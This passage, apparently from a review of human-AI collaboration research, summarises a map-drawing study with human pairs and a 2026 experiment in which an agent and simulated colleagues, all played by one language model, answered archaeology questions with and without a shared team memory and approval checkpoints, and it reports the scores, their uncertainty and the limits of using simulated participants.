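Human participants reported more alignment when the Guide could watch the Follower draw, but their routes were no more accurate (65% against 67%), so perceived agreement may be an unreliable sign of performance. With only 12 or 13 pairs in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference. Because both partners were people, the recordings show what an agent would have to infer about a teammate, but not how people think when their teammate is an agent.

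### Simulated colleagues

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) tested whether teams do better if they first write down a shared model. The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data, such as in which century the use of copper first peaked. Each team had an agent and up to two simulated people, one instructed to focus on data analysis and the other on what the question meant and how strong the evidence was.

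Some teams began by writing a shared group memory that recorded who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer would need. Some teams had approval points, where a particular member had to agree before an action took effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent alone scored 0.71.

| Simulated people in the team | Neither | Memory only | Approvals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
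| Data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Without either aid, teams did no better than the agent alone, and the largest team did worst. In the copper task, a simulated analyst asked for more evidence, but the agent did not have to wait for it. The agent answered 9th century BCE, but the correct answer was 35th century BCE. With both aids, the analyst's check came before the final calculation, and the team submitted a better-supported answer.

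The clearest result is that the largest team gained 0.13 from having both aids. Each average has a standard error of about 0.05, so the team's lead of 0.05 over the agent alone could easily be due to chance, and the study does not establish complementary performance. The memory is close to what psychologists call a team model, but by itself it had mixed effects. It may have helped mainly by letting teams choose suitable people to approve each action. The experiment cannot settle this because the researchers had assigned the approvers in advance in the teams with approvals only.

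Kotalwar and colleagues ran 1,482 sessions in which every participant, including the simulated people, was the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, with different private instructions. Running that many sessions with people would have been slow and expensive. Researchers can use such simulated participants to represent positions in a workflow, vary who sees what and who must approve what, and trace whether a useful suggestion reaches the final answer.

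Simulated people are a poor substitute for experts, because telling one copy of a model to think like a researcher does not give it knowledge that the other copies lack. They also may not tire of approving things, trust an agent too much or learn its weaknesses over several weeks, as people would. The memory stayed fixed once the work began, but the sessions were short, with about eight actions apart from messages, so it had little time to go out of date. Outdated memory was the main difficulty in the Assembly.
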